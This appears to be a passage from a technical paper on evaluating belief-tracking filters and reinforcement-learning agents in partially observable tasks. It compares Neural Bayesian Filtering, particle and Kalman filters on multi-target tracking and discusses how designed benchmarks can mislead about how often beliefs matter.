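A filter's expected log loss includes the entropy of the exact posterior, which no filter can reduce. If an object is equally likely to be under either of two cups, even the exact belief has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A filter that gives the cups probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 has an average loss of 0.714, of which only 0.020 is avoidable. On an unfamiliar task, a loss of 0.714 could come from this filter or from a perfect one that faces slightly more uncertainty. Experimenters can therefore use log loss to rank filters without an exact posterior, but not to tell how close the best one is to perfect.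 On a small instance, they can compute the entropy and subtract it from the loss.

The next table gives results from the target-tracking task. With several targets, the sensor readings arrive in random order, so the filter also has to infer which reading belongs to which target. The score compares the predicted distribution of each coordinate with its true value, and lower scores are better. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

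| Filter | One target | Three targets | Five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Bayesian Filtering, 512 particles | 1.285 | 1.087 | 0.937 |
| Neural Bayesian Filtering, 2,048 particles | 1.280 | 1.070 | 0.926 |
| Particle filter, 32,768 particles | 1.090 | 1.698 | 1.685 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter, 100 members | 1.500 | 1.025 | 0.897 |

The particle filter is the most accurate of these for one target, where Solinas and colleagues consider it close to the best attainable, but the least accurate for three or five. An experimenter who validated it on one target and then used it as the reference for five would mark better filters as wrong. The same reversal occurred between 20 and 40 dimensions in a model of chaotic dynamics.

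Another common check is to add particles until the answer stops changing. Neural Bayesian Filtering would pass it, because quadrupling the particles lowers its score for one target only from 1.285 to 1.280. But the ordinary particle filter reaches 1.090, so the learned vector must introduce an error that more particles don't remove. The proof that the method converges to the exact belief assumes that this error is zero.

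The ranking also depends on which score is used. For five targets, the Kalman filter has a slightly better score in the table than Neural Bayesian Filtering with 512 particles, but a worse log loss (31.1 compared with 22.0). The table's score treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't measure errors in how the coordinates depend on one another. The two beliefs about the occupied cells differ in this same kind of dependence.

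These results come from comparisons with the targets' true positions, not with exact posteriors. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares could supply a nearly exact posterior for one target, but the same grid for five targets would need 10³⁰ cells. RockSample is a better test of whether a filter can handle many variables, because its exact belief can be computed even with 20 rocks. A filter that fails there is unlikely to be reliable on a harder task of the same dimension. Passing would not show that the filter can handle variables that depend on one another.

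### Tasks designed to make beliefs matter

One might object that showing that beliefs matter is no discovery if the experimenter built a task in which they do. This objection could be raised against the oracle bandit, which Kuo and colleagues introduced to illustrate their suspicion that agents trained on reward alone struggle with information seeking because they learn poor representations.

The objection is partly right, because the rules of the oracle bandit guarantee that an agent that uses the oracle well will earn more reward than one that ignores it. But the rules do not determine which agents will learn to use it well. RL² could have solved the task, and it matched the predictive agent in eight other settings, including some in which the agent also had to give up reward for information. Such outcomes can be surprising. In the robot tasks of Nguyen and colleagues, agents given the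 true belief did worse than agents that had to reconstruct it.

A designed task can therefore show that agents can differ and help identify why, but it cannot show how often they do. Selecting tasks by their memory gap has the same limitation. Tao and colleagues kept the two masked-control tasks that showed the expected gap and left out a third maze because it was too hard for all the methods they tried. This is sensible for a benchmark that aims to measure progress, but the share of its tasks that reward memory is not evidence of the share elsewhere.

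To estimate how often beliefs matter, an experimenter would need to fix a rule for generating tasks before seeing any results. One could draw several hundred small POMDPs at random, compute how much an agent could gain from tracking beliefs in each, train the same agents on all of them and report how often their returns differ. Small tasks suit this because solving them exactly takes little compute. The estimate would still depend on the rule, and randomly drawn transition tables may have little in common with the problems that agents face in use.
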